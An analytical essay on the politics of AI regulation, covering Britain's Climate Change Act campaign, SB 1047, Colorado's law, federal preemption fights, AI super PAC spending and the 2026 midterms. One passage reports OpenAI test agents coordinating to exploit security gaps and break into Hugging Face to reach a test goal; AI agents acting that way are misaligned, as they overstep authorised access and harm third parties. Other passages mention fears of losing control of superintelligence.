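In May 2005, Friends of the Earth and Thom Yorke, the singer of Radiohead, launched the Big Ask, a campaign for a law requiring the British government to cut greenhouse gas emissions every year. In November 2008, the Climate Change Act became the world's first binding national climate law. Among the campaigns in an evaluation of ControlAI that lgonza co-wrote, the Big Ask went furthest towards what AI campaigners want.

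About 200,000 people wrote to their members of Parliament, and more than 100 organisations joined a coalition called Stop Climate Chaos. A parliamentary motion supporting the bill gathered 412 signatures, or 64 percent of all MPs. Such motions lapse when a parliamentary session ends, so nearly all the signatures must have come within about 18 months. That is roughly 275 MPs a year, much faster than an average over the whole campaign suggests. In November 2006, 18 months after the launch, the government announced a climate bill in the Queen's Speech, which sets out its plans for the coming session.

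Meanwhile the main parties had begun to compete over the environment. David Cameron became leader of the Conservatives in December 2005 and used climate change to show that his party was different. By September 2006 he was calling for a climate bill. The Liberal Democrats wanted one too, so the Labour government risked looking less green than the opposition if it refused. About two weeks before the Queen's Speech, the economist Nicholas Stern published a review for the Treasury arguing that unchecked climate change would cost far more than preventing it. Only a few MPs eventually voted against the bill.

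The campaign also started from a consensus it hadn't created. As the ControlAI evaluation acknowledges, people in Britain broadly accepted climate change by 2005, and only the demand for a binding law was new. Labour already had a target for cutting carbon dioxide emissions and was on course to miss it, so Friends of the Earth could ask ministers to make that target enforceable without first convincing them that the climate was changing.

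The Friends of the Earth campaign probably deserves most of the credit for the form of Britain's Climate Change Act and some for its timing, while Cameron's rivalry with Labour made the act much easier to pass. The campaign supplied the idea of legally binding emissions cuts and a draft bill, which MPs from all three main parties introduced in 2005. Bryony Worthington, one of its campaigners, later helped the government draft the act. Consensus alone can't explain the act, because other European countries were just as worried and had no such law. Party competition can't fully explain its form either, since the parties could have competed over wind farms or fuel taxes. The campaign had asked for annual targets but compromised, and the act set limits over five-year periods.

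The Big Ask shows that legislators can act on a distant, enormous danger when campaigners describe it openly, which counts against the idea that such talk hinders legislation. But British AI campaigners lack two advantages that the Big Ask had. First, no large party expects to win an election by being tougher on superintelligence than its rivals. Second, the Climate Change Act set distant targets and left later governments to decide who would pay, whereas a binding rule on frontier models would immediately affect a few rich companies that already know they would be its targets.

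### California's veto

SB 1047 would have covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have needed a written safety plan, a way to shut the model down and yearly outside audits. California's legislature passed the bill by large majorities in August 2024. Its opponents included technology companies, investors and several Californian Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. They warned that it would hurt innovation and drive developers out of the state, the same threat that worked for Swiss business on the inheritance tax.

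Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. He objected that it singled out the largest models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system was used in a risky setting or for important decisions. Critics of extinction talk make a similar argument when they ask for rules on how AI is used. Yet a year later Newsom also vetoed SB 7, which would have regulated employers' use of automated systems. His stated reason for the first veto therefore did not reliably predict which bills he would sign.

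The legislature could have overridden Newsom's veto of SB 1047 with a two-thirds vote, but it hasn't overridden a governor for more than forty years, so a governor is the obvious person to lobby. The bill got plenty of press coverage, and film stars and Elon Musk supported it, but the people fighting over it mostly worked in technology, politics and entertainment. Newsom had little reason to think that voters would punish him for a veto, and he signed the weaker SB 53 the following year.

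The legislators, not the public, had to be convinced that the danger was real, and they passed the bill. A better-informed public might still have made the veto politically riskier, as people who blame silence can argue.

### Colorado's act and the president's order

Colorado passed the kind of law that critics of extinction talk most wanted. It required companies that build or use AI for important decisions, such as hiring, lending and housing, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2024 but said he had reservations, and companies soon began asking for changes. In August 2025 legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026.

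On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which named Colorado's act as an example of harmful state regulation and claimed that its ban on discrimination might force AI models to give false answers. By the spring the act also faced a legal challenge. In May 2026, before the act had taken effect, Colorado replaced it with a narrower law.

Colorado had already delayed the act four months before Trump signed his order, so the order can't explain everything. Local companies and the governor had wanted the act changed from the start. But after the order, a state already unsure about its law also had to consider the cost of defending it against the federal government. That cost would have remained even if public attention had shifted from extinction to discrimination.

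Executive Order 14365 can't repeal state AI laws, which only Congress or the courts can override, so it works mostly through threats. It told the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered too burdensome. States with laws on that list could lose some federal broadband money. The order also asked officials to draft a federal law that would preempt state rules. A state with a large legal department and little need for the money can ignore much of this. In a smaller state, the prospect of a lawsuit may be enough to end a bill in committee, so that no legislator has to vote against it in public.

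The order threatens both laws against biased lending and laws on catastrophic risk. States still passed more than a hundred AI laws in the first half of 2026. Most were narrow, which is consistent with legislators avoiding the kind of law the order singled out, but they had been avoiding such laws before the order.

### Campaign money

In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped launch Leading the Future, a network of super PACs with more than $100 million to spend. Super PACs are political committees that may raise and spend unlimited amounts on American elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* compares the network to the cryptocurrency industry's super PACs, which spent heavily in the 2024 elections to help friendly candidates and defeat critics.

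An early target of the network was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. One advertisement attacked his past work for the data company Palantir and the company's links to immigration enforcement. The cryptocurrency committees' advertisements had likewise seldom mentioned cryptocurrency. If most voters favour AI regulation, a committee has good reason to avoid the subject, because telling them that a candidate supports it might help him. Campaign money can therefore be effective without drawing voters' attention to AI. Its main effect may be on other legislators, who see what happened to Bores and decide that an AI bill isn't worth the trouble.

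In his research on takeovers, Culpepper found that lobbying and deference mattered more than donations, which is some reason to doubt that money matters this much. But those managers were getting their way quietly, so they had less need to spend on elections. AI companies may be spending because they no longer expect to be left alone.

AI companies also disagree with one another. Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Divisions like this can help a government. Culpepper notes in his 2021 article that once British banks knew structural reform was coming after the financial crisis, they stopped fighting it together and each tried to protect itself. AI companies might do the same if they expected binding rules.

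### Who meets ministers

In Britain, where companies can't spend on elections at that scale, access to ministers matters more. The evaluation that lgonza co-wrote used government disclosures to count ministerial meetings about AI from the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025. Industry had at least 530 and ControlAI had about one. At the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which leads on AI policy, industry had 314, or roughly five a week. Google and its DeepMind laboratory had 37 meetings there, more than the 28 held by everyone outside industry combined.

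The comparison with ControlAI is misleading, as the evaluators partly admit. The count leaves out ControlAI's meetings with backbench MPs and peers, where it focused its effort. ControlAI is also one small organisation, while "industry" covers more than 50. Ministers have ordinary reasons to meet companies that build data centres or sell software to hospitals, and the disclosures don't show how many of the 530 meetings concerned regulation. The figures also don't quite match. The evaluation gives the ratio of industry to non-industry voices at the department as 8.7 to 1, but 314 to 28 is about 11 to 1.

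Either ratio is lopsided enough to matter, and the true imbalance may be greater, because the disclosures omit informal contacts and meetings with special advisers. The number of meetings doesn't measure influence, but a minister who hears from companies every day will learn their objections to a proposed rule in detail. She may never hear from a tenant whom screening software rejected or from a scientist who fears loss of control. Wei, Ezell and colleagues warn in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* that this kind of participation can become regulatory capture, in which an industry turns regulation to its own benefit at the public's expense. In a ministry that meets companies this often, who gets a meeting matters at least as much as what people say about AI, which the silence and hype accounts both treat as the main problem.

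### The race with China

*In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*, a 2024 press report, describes a loosely coordinated campaign led by IBM and Meta and joined by Nvidia, Andreessen Horowitz and the billionaire Charles Koch. The lobbyists told Congress that AI was less an existential danger than a business opportunity, and that strict safety rules would hand America's lead to China. Some important lawmakers had already softened their more worried language. The report contrasts this with the previous year, when Representative Ted Lieu, the only sitting legislator to have signed the extinction statement, called himself "freaked out" and asked for regulation.

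If this report is right, lobbying helped produce the silence that Soares and Alfour complain about. Lawmakers can stop talking about a danger because someone has given them a reason to, and another briefing on the danger won't remove that reason. The campaign is further evidence that much of the industry doesn't want politicians to fear extinction.

The strength of the China argument depends on the rule. A halt to frontier development in the United States alone could let Chinese companies catch up, which is why people who want a halt usually ask for an international one. A duty to publish a safety plan or report an accident would hardly slow companies down. A rule on biased hiring software has even less to do with the race, because how employers sort résumés doesn't affect America's position against China. China has also had binding rules on generative AI since 2023, though they largely aim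 to control the systems' output.

Talk of extinction may make some officials more willing to race to build superintelligence. A senator who accepts that it would be immensely powerful, but not that it would be uncontrollable, has a strong reason to want her own country to build it first. Telling her only half of the case for extinction risk could therefore be worse than telling her none of it. Soares would reply that this is why advocates should tell her the whole case.

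### Why did 99 senators vote against the moratorium?

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. Despite the many obstacles to regulation, the Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the moratorium.

Public attention probably doesn't explain the House's vote, which went the industry's way. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who had voted for the bill, said afterwards that she hadn't known the moratorium was in it and would have voted against it. The moratorium had drawn very little attention at that point. People who stood to lose from it then objected publicly, including forty state attorneys general, seventeen Republican governors, child safety groups, and musicians who feared losing state protection against AI copies of their voices. Morgan and Ibsen describe groups elsewhere using the same tactic, fighting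 a private bargain that left them out by making it public.

The margin exaggerates how much senators agreed. If all 47 Democrats and independents wanted the moratorium removed, only four of the 53 Republicans had to join them. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, which has a large music industry, had agreed with Ted Cruz on a shorter moratorium with exceptions for child safety and artists. She withdrew her support the day before the vote because she thought the exceptions were too weak. Once the moratorium was certain to lose, its remaining supporters gained nothing by defending it, and Cruz himself voted to remove it.

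Most voters had probably never heard of the moratorium, so their attention can't have caused the result directly. They may still have influenced it because senators considered how voters might react later. Culpepper and colleagues quote the political scientist V. O. Key, who argued that politicians worry most about latent opinion, meaning views the public doesn't yet express but might if given a reason. A senator could easily imagine an opponent's advertisement about a child harmed by a chatbot, attacking her for a vote that had stopped her state from acting. State officials' wish to keep their powers also mattered, and would have led them to resist a moratorium on many other subjects.

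The vote also shows that the difficulty of passing laws can protect regulation as well as prevent it. Opponents of SB 1047 needed only one governor to block it, and opponents of the moratorium needed only four Republican senators. Neither group had to agree on what AI rules should say. Five months later, supporters of preemption tried again through Executive Order 14365. The order revived the threat to broadband money from the Senate's version of the moratorium, but officials had to leave child safety laws out of their proposal for preemption.

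## When alarm about AI surged in 2026, did regulation follow?

Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by early December 2026. In the five months before, AI agents had broken into a company, insiders had warned of extinction, and voters had turned against data centres. Bills on frontier models made progress, but most had started before the alarm. The clearest new rules were local limits on data centres, which about forty communities voted for on 3 November.

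If public silence had been the obstacle, regulation should have become easier once warnings were widespread. Lawmakers should have taken up superintelligence and neglected jobs, discrimination and children if hype had been distracting them. Five months is a short test because legislatures seldom write and pass a law that quickly, but the order of events rules out some explanations.

### From the break-in to the accord

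Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, the site for sharing AI models. Big Technology, an industry newsletter, describes hundreds of agents coordinating to exploit gaps in the site's security to reach a goal in their test. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Newspapers could name a victim and a culprit, so the attack came closer to a focusing event than any open letter had.

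Employees of AI companies wrote their own letter, "Pacing the Frontier". In the week of 7 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in a post on X that drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios. He accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger supported him, estimated the chance of extinction within a decade at above 10 percent, and said that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Paul Christiano, who had just joined OpenAI's board, wrote that without better methods he expected humans to permanently lose control of superintelligence, and that most people could die as a result.

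On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay asking for outside evaluators inside AI companies and slower development in both the United States and China. GZERO Media reports that Sam Altman and Elon Musk quickly supported him, but President Trump rejected the idea because America might lose its lead over China. Trump wrote that all AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) President".

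Trump's refusal is hard to blame on public silence, because the people building AI had given very plain warnings and he had evidently heard them. He didn't trust those people, and complained of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres.

Two weeks later, on 29 September, Trump signed a White House accord with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, the Associated Press reported. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Its timing suggests the warnings had some effect. But it also suited companies that would rather police themselves, since they could cite it whenever a senator proposed a law.

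| Date in 2026 | Incidents and warnings | Government and voters |
|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic announces its Mythos model | |
| May | | Illinois legislators pass SB 315 |
| 4 June | | Two House members have released a draft federal bill |
| 6 July | | Illinois's governor signs SB 315 |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | |
| 23 July | | The same House members introduce the FRONTIER Act |
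| Week of 7 September | Coxon resigns and Hubinger supports him | |
| 12 September | Amodei publishes his essay | Trump rejects it within days |
| 29 September | | Trump and six companies sign the accord |
| 3 November | | Democrats win Congress; about forty communities limit data centres |
| 19 November | | One sponsor revises the FRONTIER Act |

### How large was the surge?

The 110 million views are a poor measure of alarm. X counts how often it displays a post, so the figure includes views by people who scrolled past it, laughed at it or can't vote in the United States.

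Polls are better evidence, but the most useful ones suggest that much of the hostility predated September. Gallup had already found widespread opposition to local data centres in May. In August, weeks before Coxon resigned, survey researchers questioned 1,000 American adults and found 65 percent opposed, according to their article in The Conversation, *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). The news site Heatmap found 75 percent opposed that month, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026). The questions differed, so the figures don't form a trend, but they show that most Americans already opposed data centres before the Anthropic researcher resigned.

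By election day, two thirds of voters in an NBC poll said AI would do society more harm than good. We can't tell how much of that pessimism came from the warnings without results from the same question in August.

Public concern also hadn't made AI a top priority for most voters. In an NBC News poll in October, a month after the risk of extinction was on front pages, only 3 percent of voters called AI data centres the most important issue facing the country. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) points out that nobody would have given that answer in 2024, and that many people who chose the cost of living were probably thinking partly of electricity bills. Both points are reasonable, but the share who put data centres first was still very small.

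### Laws that were already on their way

Neither the attack on Hugging Face nor the September warnings can explain Illinois's SB 315. The state's legislature had passed the bill, which aims to make the developers of the largest models more transparent and accountable, by the end of May, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The governor signed it on 6 July, five days before the attack began. California's SB 813 and AB 1405, which cover independent assessment of AI and the auditors who do it, date back to early 2025.

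Officials in Washington had started to change their minds too. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), legal researcher Charlie Bullock dates the shift to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos and its unprecedented ability to carry out cyberattacks. He writes that until then, Trump's officials had mostly dismissed the national security risks of AI and tried to override state safety laws.

A Utah bill shows the earlier attitude in practice. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator who used to work at Google, wanted the largest developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. His bill cleared a House committee without dissent. On 12 February, the White House told Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*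 (2026). By June, the White House had issued its own executive order on AI security, which Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists among the developments that preceded the federal draft.

If Bullock's date is right, a model's abilities changed more minds in the administration than any argument about extinction had. Abilities and warnings are hard to separate completely, because officials learned what the model could do from the company that built it, and the announcement was itself a kind of warning. But that warning was about hacking, which a security official could take seriously without having any opinion on superintelligence.

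The administration didn't give up on overriding state laws, either. On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission voted to seek comment on a policy statement under which federal rules would override laws like Colorado's where they conflicted.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most important federal bill came from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. They first released a discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on 4 June that the draft would block certain state AI laws for three years. Bullock thought it was the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but that as written it would do more harm than good because of the damage to state laws. On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia, signed a letter opposing the three-year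 block.

On 23 July, only a week after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. Given that timing and the bill's origin in the June draft, the attack can't have produced the bill and at most gave people a reason to read it.

The bill covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) explains that these developers would have to report incidents, keep assessing their models' safety and submit to independent audits. The Secretary of Commerce could order a company to suspend the development or use of a model, even inside the company, if it posed "an imminent catastrophic risk". A summary from Representative Lori Trahan (2026) adds that the company could demand a quick hearing at which the secretary would have to justify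 the order, and that each violation would cost up to $10 million per day.

Those powers go well beyond the plans and reports that California's SB 53 requires. In return, the July bill would have stopped states from placing new duties on developers concerning transparency about risks, outside audits and incident reports.

Lawyers call a federal law of this kind a ceiling. If it required an audit every two years, Ohio couldn't require one every year. A federal floor sets only a minimum, so Ohio could have the stricter rule but not a weaker one. Broadband Breakfast reported that on 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised bill that replaces the ceiling with a floor. She had not released the full text by the end of the month.

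The two rounds of changes probably had different causes. The preemption was narrowed in July, before anyone had heard of Coxon, and one supporter quoted by Capitol Releases credited "substantial engagement and feedback" on the June draft. The November revision followed an election in which Trahan's party won the House, where she may no longer need Republican help. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), Politico reported that she might proceed without Obernolte, who hadn't agreed to the changes. If alarm about AI led to the floor, it did so mainly by helping to elect Democrats.

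Another part of the revision looks more like a direct response to the warnings. Trahan wants companies to disclose, and auditors to examine, recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement. Coxon and Christiano had said this was what frightened them. AI companies had also been talking openly about this goal, so the provision doesn't prove that the resignation mattered. It is still the clearest sign of September's argument in a bill with a realistic sponsor.

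The FRONTIER Act is still a proposal. The House sent it to committee, and it will lapse when this Congress ends in January unless its sponsors reintroduce it.

### What did the 56 percent mean?

Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. An NBC exit poll found that 56 percent of voters considered AI and data centres "a crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. Lau and colleagues take this to mean that voters "appear to have handed lawmakers a mandate" on AI policy.

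Reports differ on what the pollsters asked, but neither version of the question can show how many people voted on extinction. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* describes the subject as "AI and data centers", as does Crowell & Moring, while Reason has "AI data centers". Reason's version asks only about data centres. The other asks about two things at once, so voters who feared extinction, whose water bills had doubled or who had lost design jobs to a chatbot could all have given the same answer. So could someone who wanted more data centres because they bring construction work.

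Exit polls can be large enough that sampling error isn't the difficulty. NPR's *Here's how some key demographic groups voted in the midterms* (2026) draws on one that the firm SSRS conducted for several news outlets, with tens of thousands of voters and a margin of error of 0.6 points. But a larger sample only makes the answers to the pollsters' chosen questions more precise.

The 56 percent is also consistent with the 3 percent from October, since a voter can call many issues major factors but only one the most important. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) similarly reported that AI data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters but not the most important issue. CBS News (2026) pointed to inflation, tariffs, immigration enforcement and the war with Iran to explain why Democrats won, and didn't mention AI.

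The survey in The Conversation gets closer to voters' reasons because it let people explain their opposition to data centres in their own words. Twenty-eight percent of respondents mentioned the environment, 15 percent noise and other effects on their quality of life, 13 percent a broad distrust of AI and its makers, and 10 percent utility costs. The distrustful group is larger than one might expect from a question about data centres. One person in it wanted AI "better regulated" and "proven safe" before any massive rollout, which is close to what frontier-safety campaigners ask for. But the survey dates from August, and environmental complaints were more than twice as common as distrust of AI.

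People who opposed data centres were also more likely to plan to vote for Democrats, even after the researchers accounted for party, ideology and demographics. The issue may have won Democrats votes, or people who had turned against Trump may have turned against data centres because he kept praising them. There is some reason to be cautious about the first explanation, because the magazine Reason cites an analysis in which Democrats who led their advertisements with data centres tended to do worse than those who didn't. Reason's explanation is that Republicans had also turned against data centres, which left Democrats with little to distinguish them. That may be right, but campaign staff in both parties had told the New York Post before the vote that the message was performing badly.

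### Forty votes against data centres

Counts of the local ballot measures vary from "nearly 40" to 45, partly because some outlets published before officials had finished counting. The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) has the most complete figures for 3 November, listing 41 measures in ten states. Voters favoured new limits or requirements in 40 of them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where they rejected extra review for large industrial projects. The claim that voters passed "over 40" measures is correct only for the whole year. Chen's *Election results 2026* (2026) reports that Ballotpedia, an encyclopaedia of American elections, counted at least 50 measures in 2026 and had results for 47. Voters favoured more limits in 46 of those.

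Many of the forty measures are narrower than the bans reported in some headlines. They apply only to facilities that draw more than 25 megawatts, or only for a period such as 180 days. Two Ohio cities, Urbana and Hubbard, did approve outright bans, each with more than three quarters of the vote, and one Kansas measure places a ten-year ban on the facilities that use the most water.

The measures are binding, unlike the White House accord, and citizens had started more than half of them. But a cap on megawatts doesn't restrict what a model may do. A company can still train the same system in another state, sell the same hiring software and offer the same chatbot to children. The National Law Review also predicts that the limits will benefit owners of existing data centres, who will face less competition and may be able to charge higher rents.

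In Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026), Jamil Davis, who organises voters in northern Florida, says that utility bills and data centres came up almost every time he asked people on their doorsteps about their problems. He doesn't mention anyone bringing up superintelligence. The article also quotes an estimate by the campaign group Data Center Resistance that technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1. Even at a tenth of that ratio, the companies and their allies would have spent far more, yet they lost nearly everywhere, as Culpepper would expect once an issue draws wide public attention.

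### What did the industry's money buy?

Leading the Future, the super PAC network that wants light federal rules, spent at least $54 million, and 41 of the 48 congressional candidates it backed won, according to the Bloomberg story *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* in NDTV Profit. Its rival Public First, which Anthropic helps fund and which wants stricter rules, spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 candidates won.

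Those rates, 85 and 59 percent, mostly reflect which races the groups entered. Leading the Future supported many candidates in safe seats who had little record on AI and would have won anyway. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that by the autumn, both networks had largely stopped supporting candidates directly in general elections.

By contrast, Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost. At most seven of Leading the Future's 48 candidates lost, so her statement could be true of that network only if it backed 13 Republicans or fewer. She may be counting other committees or only the contested autumn races. The Republican senator Darline Graham did lose in South Carolina, a state Trump had won by 18 points, even though a super PAC linked to Leading the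 Future spent more than $4 million supporting her. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, campaigned for stronger protection of children online, among other technology policies.

The network's most important victory came in June, when Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, lost his primary. The network had spent $8 million against him, and Public First had spent $15 million for him. But the win also cost the network donations. OpenAI employees protested so strongly that Greg Brockman, the company's president, withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million. The network's only named Democratic donor later said he wouldn't give again.

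Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who also wrote state AI laws, did reach the House with Public First's help. Some of the candidates the industry backed may disappoint it, too. Byron Donalds endorsed state AI regulation after Leading the Future had spent more than $2 million supporting him for governor of Florida.

Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, thinks members of Congress will now fear voters more than the industry's money. That may be true of members in competitive seats. But a donor who wants Congress to do nothing needs only enough allies to hold up a bill, and 41 winners are a useful start even if none of them owes the seat to AI money.

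### Have jobs, civil rights and children dropped out?

Democrats' expected plans for the next Congress suggest that the autumn's warnings about superintelligence did not crowd out present harms. Crowell & Moring expects them to press for legislation on data centres, frontier safety, cybersecurity, workers' welfare, civil rights and national security. Of these, only frontier safety is mainly about the catastrophic risks of frontier models, though cybersecurity and national security overlap with it.

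Senators have also made proposals about jobs. Mark Warner has proposed a fund, paid for by revenue connected with data centres, to retrain workers and help employers keep them. Mike Rounds, a Republican, has introduced a bill to set up a commission on how the job market is changing. These proposals are much milder than the frontier ones. The FRONTIER Act would let a cabinet secretary halt a company's work, whereas none of the worker-welfare proposals in the firm's account would halt a layoff. Critics of extinction talk could fairly complain about the difference, but Warner made his proposal in July, two months before the extinction warnings.

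The firm also lists civil rights among its expected priorities, but the largest practical loss in that field came in May, when Colorado replaced its discrimination law. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements". Talk of extinction in September can't have weakened the original law, because Colorado had already given it up.

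The law firm's list of priorities omits children, but they are a political concern. Representative Valerie Foushee, who co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI, promised after the election to regulate chatbots. She was one of the main beneficiaries of Public First, a group that campaigns on frontier safety and helped to elect her, but her stated plans start with a present harm.

Laws on present harms faced a more serious threat from a bargain in which companies would accept federal rules on catastrophic risk and in exchange escape state rules on everything else. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, was describing this bargain when she said that the June draft of the federal bill "trades away existing and future child safety, civil rights and consumer protection laws". Such a deal would harm the critics' cause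 even if every legislator paid close attention to biased hiring.

The July bill removed much of that danger. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the bill would leave in place state protections for minors, generally applicable laws, and rules for those who deploy or use AI, which would include employers that use hiring software. A court could still bring the danger back by reading "developer" broadly. Trahan's floor would reduce it further, if the floor survives.

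### Incidents, warnings and the votes to pass a law

Several of the new proposals respond to what AI agents did in July more than to what researchers said in September. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, want the developers and operators of AI agents to be liable for hacking. Trahan has a similar bill in the House. Representative Josh Gottheimer wants federal standards for using agents securely. A new caucus of more than two dozen House members from both parties plans to act as a rapid-response group when an AI system malfunctions or someone compromises it.

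A separate bill addresses the extinction warnings. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. It would prohibit the release of superintelligence and pause advanced development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. The bill may also reflect the incidents, since one of its criteria for superintelligence is the ability to get into secured systems without authorisation, which OpenAI's agents had just done to Hugging Face.

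Some politicians, like the pollsters, combined the two subjects. William Lawrence won a House seat in Michigan by opposing local data centres and also called for a pause in AI development. In Georgia, Senator Jon Ossoff used his victory speech to attack "tech titans" who build bunkers while warning that their own creations could cause extinction. He made the warning a reason to be angry with rich companies, as critics such as Timnit Gebru have long wanted people to be. He evidently didn't think the line was too risky to use, though his decisive win doesn't show that it gained him votes.

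The bill that has moved furthest would change federal permitting and protect electricity customers from the costs of data centres. The Senate voted 73 to 25 on 9 November to advance the bipartisan bill, which does not address extinction or hacking. Congress might also restrict exports of AI chips before the end of the year, after a scandal over Nvidia's dealings with China gave both parties a reason to act.

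Democrats still lack the votes for a stricter law. They have 56 senators and need 60 to get past a filibuster, as Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out. Overriding a Trump veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives if every member voted, which is 11 more senators and about 31 more representatives than they have. Democrats also have to agree among themselves. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker, has not ruled out a special House panel on AI, but Lau and colleagues note that some incoming committee leaders have been lobbying against it to protect their own committees' jurisdiction.

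States face fewer obstacles to regulating AI. Democrats took full control of six more state governments and will hold 30 governorships, their first majority since 2011. In Utah, Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in the June primary by 69.5 to 30.5 percent, four months after the White House condemned his bill. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that when Fiefia was asked about a three-year freeze on state laws, he said, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." He also told a panel in Washington on 1 December that he would bring back his bill.
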